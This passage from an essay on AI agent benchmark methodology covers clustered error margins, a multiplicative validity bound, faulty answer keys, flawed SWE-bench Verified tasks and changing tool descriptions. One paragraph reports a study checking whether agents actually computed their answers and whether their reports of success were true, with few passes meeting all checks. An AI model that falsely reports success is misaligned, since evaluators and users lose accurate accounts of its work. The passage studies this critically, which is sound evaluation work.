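where p_t is the score on template t, p̄ is the overall score and T is the number of templates. For Gemma-7b with the minimal prompt, a score of 40 per cent on the drug-likeness template and 90 per cent on each of the other nine would fit the published figures. The standard error is then 4.7 points and the margin about ±9. Even that is probably too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites research showing that such estimates come out too small when there are few groups, with about 50 as the usual minimum.

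The right margin depends on the claim. If a developer only wants to know how the agent will do on these ten kinds of question with new molecules, the templates aren't a sample from a larger set, and a margin of about ±2 points is right. The wide margin applies to claims about chemistry questions in general, because the ten templates then stand in for all the others the developer could have written. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalized accuracy, and notes that evaluators often don't make clear which one they are estimating.

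Adding molecules to each template does little to support the broader claim. With ρ at 0.3, using 1,000 molecules per template instead of 100 raises the effective sample size only from 32.6 to 33.3. Writing 100 templates with ten molecules each keeps the total at 1,000 questions but raises the effective sample size to 270 and cuts the margin of error to about ±4 points.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can do the calculation by resampling whole groups of questions, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does with its templates. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) favours a regression model that also estimates how difficult each item is. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests several methods on simulated groups of questions. A Bayesian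 method did better than the standard ones by letting the success rate vary from group to group around an overall rate.

A comparison between two agents is often more precise than either agent's score. If both agents do poorly on the same templates, subtracting one result from the other on each item cancels much of the variation. Miller recommends this paired comparison, and the allowance for related questions then applies to the differences.

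### Whether errors multiply

Some questions are faulty, some results change from run to run and some correct answers get the wrong mark. Caban proposes a rule for how such problems combine:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability being tested, V₂ is how closely simulated users behave like real ones, and V₃ is how well the marking agrees with an independent standard. If the three stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of their validity, overall validity under the rule is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42.

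Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it depends on the problems being independent. A simple count shows what happens when they aren't. Take 100 items, of which 30 have a faulty question, 20 have an unrealistic user and 25 get the wrong mark:

| How the faults fall | Items with no fault |
|---|---|
| on the same items as far as possible | 70 |
| independently | 42 |
| always on different items | 25 |

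So 42 is not an upper limit, because overlapping faults leave more items sound. As Caban warns, shared biases can push the true figure below the product, for example when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and mark the answers. But overlap can also push it above. The count also simplifies his definitions. His three quantities are a distance between distributions, a correlation and a measure of agreement, and it isn't obvious what their product measures.

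He does not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examines. Three of the four benchmarks use a fixed marking rule, so there is no agreement between markers to measure. One of his inputs is also doubtful. For the shop tasks in τ-bench, he sets V₁ at 0.62, based on the do-nothing agent's 38 per cent score on the airline tasks. Using its 6 per cent score on the shop tasks would give 0.94 and raise the product of the first two terms from 0.55 to 0.83.

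The model is of little use for a set like CACTUS, which has no simulated user and a fixed marking rule. Caban makes a more useful point, warning that such a rule can give the same mark every time and still be wrong. He cites a study in which substring matching agreed with two human markers at a kappa of only 0.049, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.835.

The effect of a faulty key is easy to work out for yes/no questions. Let a be the agent's true accuracy and e the share of wrong answers in the key. If the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's,

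measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time scores 94.1 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 86.0 per cent. The gap between them shrinks only from 9 points to 8.1, but no agent can score much above 95 per cent without cheating.

Faulty items also make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks, mostly tests that reject valid solutions. That rate applies only to these hard tasks, but the roughly 82 faulty ones are still 16 per cent of the 500 tasks in the set.

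Counting overlapping problems is better than multiplying estimates of them. Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to 84 passes by five agents on professional tasks: whether the benchmark's grader gave the same result when rerun, whether the agent computed its answer, whether its report of success was true, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. Passes whose grader could not be rerun counted as failing the checks, so some of the other 65 may have been sound. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 42.2 per cent of 180 passes met all four conditions.

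The owner of a domain set can do this on 100 random items by checking each key independently, running the agent five times and reading the marks. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping items that have no valid answer, changing their key to "N/A" and telling the model that some questions can't be answered.

### Changes after the key is frozen

A fixed answer key keeps scores comparable, but the correct answers can change. MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, has a newer version, MELD 3.0. According to Krohn-Grimberghe, conflicts between versions were one of the three main causes of error when models worked without the formula. If the key uses the old version, an agent that follows current practice loses marks.

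Tool descriptions also change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues edited descriptions, input names and tool lists without changing what the tools did. To check that such edits were realistic, they read 11 entries in the public change logs of Notion and Stripe, and nine resembled their edits. In 300 dialogues, the edits broke 22 of the calls that Qwen3.5-9B had got right. In 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the edits were heavier, they broke 45. Added tools caused most of these failures. An agent that scored 85 per cent with ten tools may therefore do worse once its developer adds an eleventh, even if every old question still has the same answer.

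Feeding the specific errors back to the model recovered 19 of the 22 lost calls and 33 of the 45. Error feedback doesn't help when a tool's results change. To handle such changes, the developer can rerun the answer-key script after every update, which for CACTUS takes 1,000 direct calculations and no language model.

Simply replacing the old key with the new one would be a mistake, because if an update breaks the TPSA calculator, the agent's answers and the new key change together and the score stays at 97 per cent. The developer has to compare the two keys, and a chemist has to decide whether each difference is a bug, a new convention or a correction. An agent that reads live data needs two question sets, one on a stored copy of the data for comparing agents over time, and a smaller one on the live source, with the key recomputed at each run.
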